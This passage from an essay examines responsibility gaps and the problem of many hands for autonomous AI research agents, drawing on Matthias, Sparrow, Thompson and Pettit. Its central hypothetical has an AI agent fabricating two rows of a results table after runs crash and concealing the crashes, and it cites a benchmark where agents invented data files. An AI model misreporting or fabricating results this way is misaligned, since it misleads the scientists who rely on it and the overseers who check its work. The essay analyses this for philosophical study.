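# Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands in autonomous research agents

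## Responsibility, blame and automated research: the basic ideas

A responsibility gap is a case in which blame, or some other form of responsibility, seems appropriate but no one fittingly bears it. Philosophers have argued since 2004 that machines that learn can open such gaps, because the people who make and use them may be unable to control or foresee their behaviour. An older debate, which began in 1980, concerns the problem of many hands in large organisations. Many people contribute to what an organisation does, so it can be difficult or even impossible to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome.

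Both difficulties arise with research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks (planning, coding, running experiments, writing up results) without step-by-step human direction. Companies often market them as "AI scientists". If an agent reports a result it never obtained, other researchers may rely on it and lose time or money. Whether anyone is responsible for that loss depends first on what "responsible" means.

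### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsibility" with a 1968 story about a drunken sea captain, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain claims that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths of many passengers. Hart distinguished causal responsibility, role responsibility (the duties of being a captain, a doctor or a mother), capacity responsibility (the ability to understand and direct one's conduct) and liability responsibility. He included several things under liability that can occur without one another.

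Antony Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, separates two of them with a more everyday case. Your parked car is badly damaged, and a driver tells you that he ran into it. He caused the damage, but he may not deserve blame for it. You can still demand an explanation, and you can fairly criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. Duff uses "answerability" for this obligation to give others an account of one's reasons and conduct, which a person can have without being at fault. He argues that in ordinary moral life people have to answer even for harm they cause by pure accident.

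Whether the driver is to blame depends on his explanation. If he swerved to avoid a small boy, he was justified. If he looked after the car conscientiously and the steering suddenly failed, he has an excuse. If he swerved to avoid a snail, or was not paying attention, he is still to blame despite his explanation. He is then culpable, meaning that he deserves blame for a wrong because he had enough control and knowledge and no excuse. On Duff's account, answerability creates a presumption of blame, and it is up to the person answering to defeat it.

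A person can have to pay for harm without being to blame for it. The driver whose steering failed deserves no blame, but someone still has to pay for the repairs, and it may be an insurer who had no part in the accident. The law sometimes also punishes people who are not at fault. Duff's example is a British offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing, or having any way of knowing, that it is happening. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust because a conviction condemns the person. This objection has less force against a duty only to compensate, which need not condemn anyone.

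The remaining, forward-looking sense is role responsibility, meaning the duties a person has because of their position. A captain has a duty to keep the ship safe, for example, and a driver has a duty to keep the car in working order before anything has gone wrong. Someone who breaches such a duty can be to blame for harm they could not have prevented when it happened. A driver whose steering failed after years without a service could not have avoided the collision at that moment, but he could have avoided it earlier by having the car serviced.

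### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if they could have influenced or avoided it (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might happen (the epistemic condition). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both conditions back at least to Aristotle. Ordinary excuses work by showing that one of them was not met.

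Lack of control is the simplest reason a person can help cause harm without being to blame for it. If a running child barges into a guest, who then knocks over a valuable vase, the guest is part of the cause but is not to blame.

Ignorance can excuse someone even when they had full control of their action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger, but he did not know that he was starting a treadmill.

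People act under compulsion when they know what they are doing but have no acceptable alternative, such as a cashier who empties the till at gunpoint. Some writers treat this as a failure of control. Others treat freedom to act as a separate condition for responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) does.

Of these excuses, ignorance is the most contested. Most philosophers accept that it fails when the ignorance is itself blameworthy. Suppose a sign above John's button warned that it starts the treadmill, and he did not bother to read it. Holly Smith called this kind of failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later, and John's blame for Mary's arm derives from it. Michael Zimmerman built a sceptical argument on this idea. If blame always requires awareness, then John is to blame for ignoring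 the sign only if he realised at the time that he was doing wrong and what might result. If he did not, we have to look for a still earlier act, and the same question arises about that one. Few careless people ever knowingly did wrong in this way, so on Zimmerman's view much everyday blame is misplaced.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and many philosophers reject the requirement of conscious awareness behind it. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed her mind that evening. As Greenberg's *What does it say about me* presents it, Hart's own account starts from the commonplace idea that responsibility requires the capacity to have done otherwise, which a forgetful babysitter normally has. On this account, people can be responsible for negligence, which is failing to take the care a reasonable person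 in their position would take. Recklessness is worse, because the reckless person knows about a risk and goes ahead, indifferent to it.

All of these pleas assume someone who could have been to blame. Small children are different, because no one can reasonably demand adult conduct of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes them as exempt from blame rather than excused. Most philosophers think present computer systems cannot be to blame either. Some argue that a machine cannot suffer and so cannot be punished, others that it lacks understanding or the right kind of autonomy. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders disagree and would hold artificial agents "accountable", much as people correct a dog that damages property, but they still deny that such agents are morally responsible.

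### What a research agent does

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that form, test and revise hypotheses, and distinguishes these from assistants that work under close human direction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use a less demanding definition, which includes any system built on a language model in which the system rather than a human selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

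The best-documented example that runs from idea to manuscript is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described it in *Nature* in March 2026. It works on machine learning, where experiments take place entirely on a computer. Given a research area, it generates ideas and experimental plans, searches the literature and discards any idea too close to existing work. It then writes code, runs it, saves the measurements to files and keeps notes in the style of an experimental journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference paper section by section, adding citations. A separate automated reviewer then scores the manuscript. The whole process takes from several hours to more than fifteen in the more open-ended of the system's two versions.

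Runs often fail. In the version that starts from human-written code, the system captures the error message and tries up to four times to fix the error. The open-ended version explores many variants of an experiment in parallel. It labels any variant that crashes as "buggy", stores the error and may return to that variant later. A record of the failure therefore exists, regardless of what appears in the manuscript.

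To test the output on human reviewers, Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three regardless of the reviews. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. Still, a paper in which no human had written or altered a line passed ordinary peer review. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) reports that the 2024 version could produce papers for as little as $15 each, a price at which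 one scientist can commission far more drafts than they can check.

### The people around the agent

"Autonomous" describes how the agent works between instructions. It does not mean that no one else is involved. A typical paper of this kind depends on at least the following people and organisations:

- The model developer trains the underlying language models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this for The AI Scientist, which used an OpenAI model to generate ideas and an Anthropic model to write code.
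- The agent builder connects the models to tools, writes their standing instructions and settles what happens when a run fails. Model developers and agent builders are both developers in the broad sense.
- The deploying lab is the university, company or institute that puts the agent to work and makes the rules, if there are any, for its use.
- The supervising scientist sets the agent its task and decides what to do with the output.
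- Co-authors put their names to the paper, sometimes after working on only one part of it.
- Reviewers advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it.

One person can fill several of these roles. In the *Nature* study, the people who built the agent also supervised it. They chose the most promising output at each stage, read many of the finished papers and checked that the code behind the submissions did what the text claimed. Outsiders often have less information. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

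Journals do not accept AI systems as authors, and most philosophers think that a research agent cannot deserve blame.

### The fabricated table

Suppose a scientist asks a research agent to test a new training method on five datasets and write up the results. Three runs finish and two crash. The agent fills the two missing rows of the results table with plausible numbers and does not mention the crashes in the draft. The execution log, which records what the agent ran, read and wrote, shows both crashes, but the scientist reads only the draft and submits it. The paper passes review, and another group loses three months building on the method because they believe it works on all five datasets.

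The two rows are fabricated results, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, because the paper reports them as obtained although no observation or computation produced them. The story is plausible. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, documents agents that ran into errors and then produced made-up data files.

If a doctoral student had typed in those rows, the student would clearly be to blame, having known that the runs had crashed and been able to leave the cells blank. But an agent entered the false numbers, and the people involved were all further removed. Each of them contributed, because the harm might well not have happened without the model, the agent software, the lab's decision to use it, the scientist's submission or the reviewers' approval. Yet none of them chose the false rows. The model developer had never heard of this experiment. The agent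 builder wanted finished papers, but not false ones. The scientist and the co-authors believed the table, and the reviewers saw five rows of ordinary-looking numbers.

Each of them can therefore plead ignorance or lack of control, and the other group can reply that they should have known or should have checked. How good that reply is depends partly on what the epistemic condition requires, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that a person must have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have foreseen harm of some more general kind. The scientist surely did not expect invented numbers in rows four and five, but she may well have known that agents' reports are sometimes wrong.

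The group that lost three months may also want an explanation, some compensation, someone to blame, and an assurance that the next table will be real. Different people could owe the group these things, and for one or more of them there may be nobody who does. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines the problem of many hands as one where a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can. For the fabricated table to fit that definition, every individual would need a valid excuse, and together they would have to form a collective that could be held responsible. Two technology companies, a university lab and a few anonymous reviewers who have never met do not obviously form one.

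## The argument that learning systems leave no one to blame

The people involved with the fabricated table all plead ignorance or lack of control. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, these excuses can be valid for everyone at once. His examples were elevators and robot pets rather than research agents, but his article gave the problem its name, and much of the later debate starts from it.

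### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary objects. A candle has an unwritten operating manual, in the sense that nearly everyone knows how to use one and what it will do. If someone burns down their house with a candle that behaved as candles do, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not part of normal use. A manual, written or not, specifies how a device will behave and so gives the user control over it. Responsibility goes with that control. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

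1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict.
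4. No manual can specify the behaviour of such a machine in advance, so the operator never receives the control that a manual normally passes on.
5. The maker does not keep that control either, because the behaviour depends on what the machine learned after it left the maker's hands.
6. Some harms therefore occur over which neither had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

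Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap. For most of the article he treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the conclusion sound broader than it is. The law can make people pay for harm they did not control, as it does with Duff's polluters, so the argument applies mainly to blame.

His first example is a vehicle on Mars that a technician on Earth steers by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. Whenever it crosses a stretch of terrain, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later uses these records to judge similar-looking ground. It falls into a hole again, but this time the technician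 gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on records it gathered on Mars, which were never part of the program.

This pair of cases supports the argument less than it seems to. Nobody was to blame for the accident in the remote-control version either, so adding learning did not remove anyone's blame.

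A better case is software that controls the elevators in a tall office building and adjusts its own settings to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the shortest overall waiting time. But the proof does not show what the elevators will do on a particular afternoon, because their settings have changed since installation. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait and is not responsible for it.

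Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms in return, which can cause patients great distress and expense. He argues that the programmer is excused because this was the best anyone could do and the machine's limits were clear beforehand. This defence differs from the elevator company's because the designers foresaw false alarms and chose to allow them. If they are blameless, it is because they chose well, which in Duff's terms is a justification rather than an excuse. The example shows that harm can occur without fault, but it does not support the claim that learning makes harm unforeseeable.

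### Error as a built-in feature

Matthias argues that a learning machine can make mistakes without being badly built, so the rule that blames the maker of an exploding candle does not apply. Error is an unavoidable feature of reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. He describes an elevator controller in a 90-floor tower with 16 elevators. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the controller does best if it leaves idle elevators waiting there, and afterwards it has to stop doing so. It can learn this only by trial and error, and some trials will go badly. A maker who removed every error would also remove the controller's ability to adapt.

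Makers also find it hard to see what a system has learned. Older symbolic programs store explicit rules, which a programmer can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights, and Matthias thought people could find out what the matrix contained only by testing the network's behavior. Researchers can now read some of what a network has learned directly. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time.

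How much of this applies to research agents is debatable. The language model inside such an agent normally keeps the same weights throughout a project, while the material it works from, such as notes, retrieved papers and error messages, changes from step to step. The model is still hard to interpret, though less so than Matthias thought, and the agent's behaviour depends on surroundings that its developer never sees. But the developer can test the same model before release, which the elevator company could not do with settings that did not yet exist. Inventing numbers is also unlike the errors that Matthias excuses. An elevator that waits at the wrong floor produces information that its controller needs, whereas an agent that fills in a crashed run's row with invented numbers learns nothing about the training method.

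### Two concessions

Two of Matthias's notes limit his conclusion. In one, he grants that the elevator company might be responsible for selling such elevators if its manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He sets this aside because it concerns the sale and not the half-hour wait. But responsibility for the sale is hard to separate from responsibility for the wait. The driver who skipped years of servicing was to blame for the collision because of that omission, and a company that kept quiet about a known danger seems to be in much the same position when it comes about.

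In the other note, Matthias considers having an expert verify each of the cancer program's diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He calls this the trivial solution and rejects it, because the program exists for places that have no expert, and nobody would need the machine if an expert always came with it. He adds in his conclusion that some machines work too fast for a human to supervise, or have better information than the supervisor.

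The argument does not apply very well to the fabricated table. The supervising scientist is an expert in her own field, and the execution log shows both crashes. She could have read the log and still benefited from using the agent. The argument applies better if she commissions a hundred drafts at $15 each, because reading every log could use up much of the time the agents save.

### One unpredictable act and a whole kind of act

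Matthias's argument is weakest where it infers from the machine's unpredictability that the people around it lack control. He shows that nobody could predict a particular act, such as this elevator stranding this passenger on this afternoon. To excuse everyone, he needs the stronger claim that nobody could foresee acts of this kind. A building manager who knows that the elevators will sometimes strand people can consider that when deciding whether to install them and what precautions to take. Matthias's own account of reinforcement learning makes the stronger claim hard to believe, because if errors are unavoidable, the maker can be sure that some will occur.

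He answers this in a footnote, where he grants that the behaviour is statistically predictable. But he says that a figure such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. This sets the standard too high. The epistemic condition does not require certainty about what will happen, and nobody is certain of the outcome when driving a car or prescribing a drug. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the same point about anyone who switches on an autonomous system knowing that it may err. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that AI can open responsibility gaps, but he too denies that unpredictability alone absolves makers and operators.

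Part of the argument still holds. People may reasonably run some risks if they take proper care, so foreseeing a kind of harm does not by itself put anyone at fault. If everyone involved took proper care, there may be no one to blame. But then their care excuses them, and whether the machine learned matters much less.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on unpredictability alone. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the bombing would frighten other troops. It has made no targeting error, and its orders were not confused. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow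 asks who should face it in this case.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. Sparrow's more important reason for not blaming them is that a system with enough autonomy to learn from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do once the children have left home.

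The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, having accepted the risk by deploying the weapon. Armies already hold the officer who orders long-range artillery fire responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons whose autonomy amounts only to unreliability. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the weapon's actions but don't determine them.

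Sparrow disagrees with Matthias here, holding that an officer who uses a machine that is merely hard to predict remains responsible for the results. To excuse the officer, Sparrow must also claim that the machine acts on its own ends, and he admits that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold it responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. None of this would be punishment unless the robot's suffering moved us as human suffering does, so that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. But a robot like that would be a moral person whose destruction in battle should trouble us as much as a soldier's death,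 so the army would have lost its main reason for using robots.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to deserve punishment. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people killed, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer who is blamed for something outside their control. Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons.

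Sparrow's prohibition does not transfer easily to research, since it rests on a principle about killing, and honest errors in science often have no culprit. His distinction between artillery and child soldiers is more useful. If the agent that filled in the two rows is like an artillery piece that sometimes misses, the scientist is in the officer's position and may well be to blame. On Sparrow's argument, she escapes blame only if the agent is more like a child soldier. In 2007 he thought that existing weapons were still comparable to artillery. Research agents are somewhat less so because they select many of their own intermediate steps, but they do this in pursuit of a goal someone else has set, which falls well short of having ends of their own.

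Sparrow's discussion of human oversight is closer to the case of the fabricated table. He thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that the speed of combat and the weakness of communication links would push armies to drop the requirement. Even with the requirement in place, the person may depend on a machine for the facts. A fighter pilot, for example, may see icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe, each based on a computer's interpretation of sensor data. Sparrow doubted that we can simply hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The scientist who approves a draft depends on the agent's table in a similar way, but she has far more time than a pilot to check it.

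### Could the machine itself be to blame?

If a research agent could be culpable, there would be something to blame even when everyone around it had a good excuse. Sparrow's objection concerns punishment, so it may not rule out blame, since people blame the dead but cannot punish them. Carissa Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021) gives an objection that does not depend on punishment. She compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. In her view, a zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but not for a moral reason. She argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experience of pain, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, it treats the person's struggle as an instruction, not as a reason to help. Véliz adds that people cannot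 persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently.

Taken literally, that last claim looks dated, since people now change what language models do by giving them reasons in ordinary language. Véliz could answer that those words are just another instruction. The disagreement is then about what distinguishes responding to a reason from following an instruction.

Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could have the four capacities she considers necessary for moral agency without having conscious experience. These are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Action is the simplest case. Acting for a reason involves beliefs, desires and intentions, which often come with no particular feeling. Someone can take a passport to Zurich because they believe that Switzerland is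 a country, without that belief feeling like anything. Semler does require that information be available for memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness and distinguish from felt experience. She does not claim that existing AI systems qualify as moral agents, and she thinks that simply using a moral concept is not enough to possess it.

List argues for the same possibility by comparing AI systems with companies. He thinks an entity is fit to bear responsibility if it can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. Many philosophers accept that some companies meet these conditions, for example through compliance departments and ethics committees. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet them too. The comparison is imperfect because, as Semler points out, a company at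 least contains conscious people.

List does not think that agency is enough for moral responsibility. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent with goals, alternatives to choose from and control over what it does. Some AI systems may meet these conditions, but the great apes plausibly do too, and we do not hold them morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* is more sceptical, arguing that robots do not seem to be moral agents even if we grant them the relevant control and knowledge.

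There is also a practical objection to penalizing the system itself. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) observes that engineers can easily design a system to respond to penalties, but can just as easily design it to stop responding, and can delete any memory its aversion depends on. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) nonetheless considers imposing sanctions on some AI systems themselves, especially where no owner can be found. This would be a way to limit harm and would not require anyone to think the system deserved blame.

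Ordinary people sometimes blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. These reactions do not show that the AI was culpable, but they suggest that a lab might escape some criticism by letting its agent take the blame.

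In the case of the fabricated table, the agent had information that two runs had crashed, and the model inside it could very probably produce a correct statement that inventing data is misconduct. Véliz and Semler would disagree about whether any such system could have moral understanding, but the answer would change little for the people involved. On List's account, operators, owners and designers keep whatever responsibility comes with their own part in what a system does. A culpable agent would be responsible alongside them, and if it had no money it could not compensate the group that lost three months.

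### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one concerning culpability. They argue that AI also threatens other forms of responsibility, and that gaps can open without machine learning, for instance in large organisations.

A *culpability gap* opens when AI makes prediction and control so difficult that everyone who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car, where the driver, the manufacturer, several software companies and a regulator all contributed but none could individually have predicted or prevented it. They worry that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to take care. But they think the gap can be avoided, because a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing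 that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour can be culpable for that decision. The fabricated table opens a culpability gap only if every person's excuse is good, and the scientist's looks doubtful because she could have opened the log.

*Moral accountability* is the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, which is close to what Duff calls answerability. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient. The scientist faces a similar problem when the other group asks about rows four and five. She can use the log to explain most of what happened, but not why the agent invented numbers instead of leaving the cells blank. The developer may not be able to explain that either. The table therefore creates a gap in moral accountability, though a lab can make it much smaller by keeping its logs.

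*Public accountability* is the duty of public officials to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who were unable or unwilling to say why the welfare systems they ran for some US states had failed. The table does not create a gap in public accountability if it harms only another research group. It would if, say, a health agency based a policy on the paper and could not tell citizens where the figures came from.

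*Active responsibility* is forward-looking. It is missing when people who design or use AI do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or realise it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that limiting the bad effects of her company's products is not her job. Another is a soldier who knows the law but has too little training with a new weapon, or cannot resist pressure from superiors. This is the clearest gap in the case of the table, and it existed before the agent wrote anything. The agent builder wanted finished papers, the scientist read only the draft, and apparently it was nobody's job to compare the table with the log.

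Not everyone thinks that these four problems belong together. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* uses the term for cases where leading theories assign less responsibility for a harm than strong intuitions demand. Better explanations of an algorithm could improve public accountability and still leave nobody to blame. Under a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which the survey presents as plausible, a gap exists if a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A research agent seems to be at least a minimal agent, and a doctoral student who typed in the two rows would clearly have been responsible. It is still disputed whether anyone is responsible when the agent does it.

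## How many contributors can leave no one to blame

Responsibility gaps can arise without machines. Dennis Thompson, the political theorist who named the problem of many hands, was writing about government officials. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that the usual practice of blaming either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole distorts the idea of responsibility. He proposed examining the excuses of individual officials instead.

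### Why Thompson returns to individuals

The head of a large organisation is simple to blame but often could not have prevented the harm. Blaming that person may also achieve little. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for the people who made the mistakes often ends there. The director of the scientist's institute could publicly take responsibility for the fabricated table, and nobody would learn why the draft went out unchecked.

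The case for blaming the organisation is stronger. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, reports its defenders' claim that the organisation is best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms. He thinks it makes sense to fine or condemn organisations, whether or not they are moral agents. But he objects to blaming *only* the organisation, because that treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused, however much or little each did. The members still suffer the consequences, and individual officials still have to put things right.

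Thompson's criteria are close to the control and epistemic conditions. Under them, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which excuses to accept.

One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In organisations this is often true, since one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses a reviewer who approves a bad paper because any other reviewer would have done the same, it would excuse each of them too, leaving no one to blame. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other sufficient action.

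He accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it was deliberate or negligent. In his view, an oil company executive can be blamed without having foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure, as long as the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable, for example because the crews had strong incentives to finish quickly. The same distinction between a particular act and a kind of act is a problem for Matthias's argument. An agent builder who designs software to produce finished papers, whatever happens to the runs, has created a rather similar pressure.

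Officials also say that they had no choice. Thompson thinks they usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having few options reduces a person's blame but rarely removes it. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. A scientist with a hundred drafts to check may truthfully say that she had no time to read a hundred logs, though she could perhaps have submitted fewer papers.

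How easily anyone can be blamed also depends on how the harm is described. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but much easier to name the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the other group's loss of three months has many causes, including its own decisions, but the failure to compare the table with the log before submission can be traced to a few people in one lab.

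Thompson thinks this approach can go much further than people usually assume, but that it has a limit. After we have given everyone their share of blame for an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm still seems out of proportion to the combined faults. Some philosophers would deny that anything is left over. *Who Is Responsible* sets out a view on which each participant in a joint killing is fully responsible for it, even if a million people each add a single grain of sand. But that view concerns people who knowingly act together, and nobody knowingly helped to put false rows in the table.

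To deal with what is left over, Thompson would give named people the job of overseeing how an organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame for future failures of oversight. He notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands.

### Not knowing who is to blame, and there being no one

Thompson describes the problem as one of identifying who is responsible. This covers two different situations: somebody is to blame but outsiders cannot find out who, or all the facts are known and nobody is to blame.

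An investigation can help fill in missing facts if the investigators want it to. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 published a 567-page report that deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It described management failures in phrases such as "information was not shared", without naming the people who failed to share it. One of the commission's chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson argues that avoiding individual blame weakened the commission's proposals for reform, because a job is difficult to redesign without knowing what the person who held it did wrong and what alternatives they had.

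It is much easier to work out who was careless with the fabricated table, because the lab has the execution log and can find out who opened the log. If the lab deletes the log, or if five people used the same agent through a shared account, outsiders may not be able to tell who was careless, but better record-keeping would prevent this.

No record can help if nobody is to blame. Van de Poel and colleagues call this a problem of many hands only if the collective is responsible. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a broader concept in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018). They define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, whether or not the collective is.

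The difference matters for the table because the contributors do not obviously form a collective. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a merely random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its members. If every contributor had a valid excuse, there would be a void but probably no problem of many hands in van de Poel's sense. This would be worse for the group that lost three months, because it would have no organisation to blame either.

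### Three reviewers who would all reject the paper

The best-known argument that responsibility voids occur comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In his example, which Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, three co-workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable, and they will buy the device only if a majority answers yes to each question. Each worker answers no to a different question. Every question therefore passes two to one, and the workers give up the pay although all of them were against it.

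The same thing could happen in peer review. Suppose a journal asks three reviewers whether a paper's data are real, its code is sound and its statistics are right. The journal approves the paper if a majority answers yes to each question.

| | Data real? | Code sound? | Statistics right? | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
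| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject, 3 to 0 |

The journal approves the paper because it takes a separate majority vote on each question. A reviewer will reject the paper over one serious doubt, but the journal rejects it only if at least two reviewers have the same doubt. Here each reviewer's doubt is about a different question, so the other two outvote it. If the journal had asked for an overall verdict instead, all three reviewers would have voted to reject the paper.

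Suppose the paper contains the fabricated table. Reviewer A can point out that she opposed publication, and so can the others. Pettit thinks such a defence succeeds for every member of his workers' committee, including the chair, because each opposed the decision and none could have seen the likely effect of the voting procedure. The workers' spouses, who think the pay cut unfair, can then blame only the group as a whole. He also worries that if members can escape blame in this way, they have a reason to arrange for the group to do what suits them without any individual taking the blame.

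Whether a group can be to blame depends on what kind of group it is. The three reviewers together reached a verdict that none of them shares, which is some reason to treat the group as more than the sum of its members. But they are anonymous and have no contact with one another, so they would struggle to meet List's conditions for responsibility. They cannot notice that their combined verdict is absurd or change the rule that produced it. The journal is a better candidate for blame, since it has an editor, keeps the reports and can change how it counts votes.

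The editor's role may also undermine Pettit's conclusion that no individual is to blame, since the editor chose to count by question and could have looked at the three reports together. Pettit can stipulate that nobody could foresee the result. That may be fair the first time it happens, but it is much less convincing when the editor has used the procedure for years.

### A test for finding responsible individuals

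Braham and van Hees think Pettit reaches his conclusion too quickly because he has not said what else the voters could have done. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person acted autonomously, helped to cause it and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They use game theory to make the last two conditions precise.

Under the NESS test of causation, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", a person helps to cause an outcome if they are a necessary member of a group that is enough to produce it. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, though any two of them could have done it. On the simplest test of causation, nobody rescued the jogger, because the rescue would have happened without any one of them. On the NESS test, all three helped to cause it, because each belongs to a pair that could lift the trunk only with both members.

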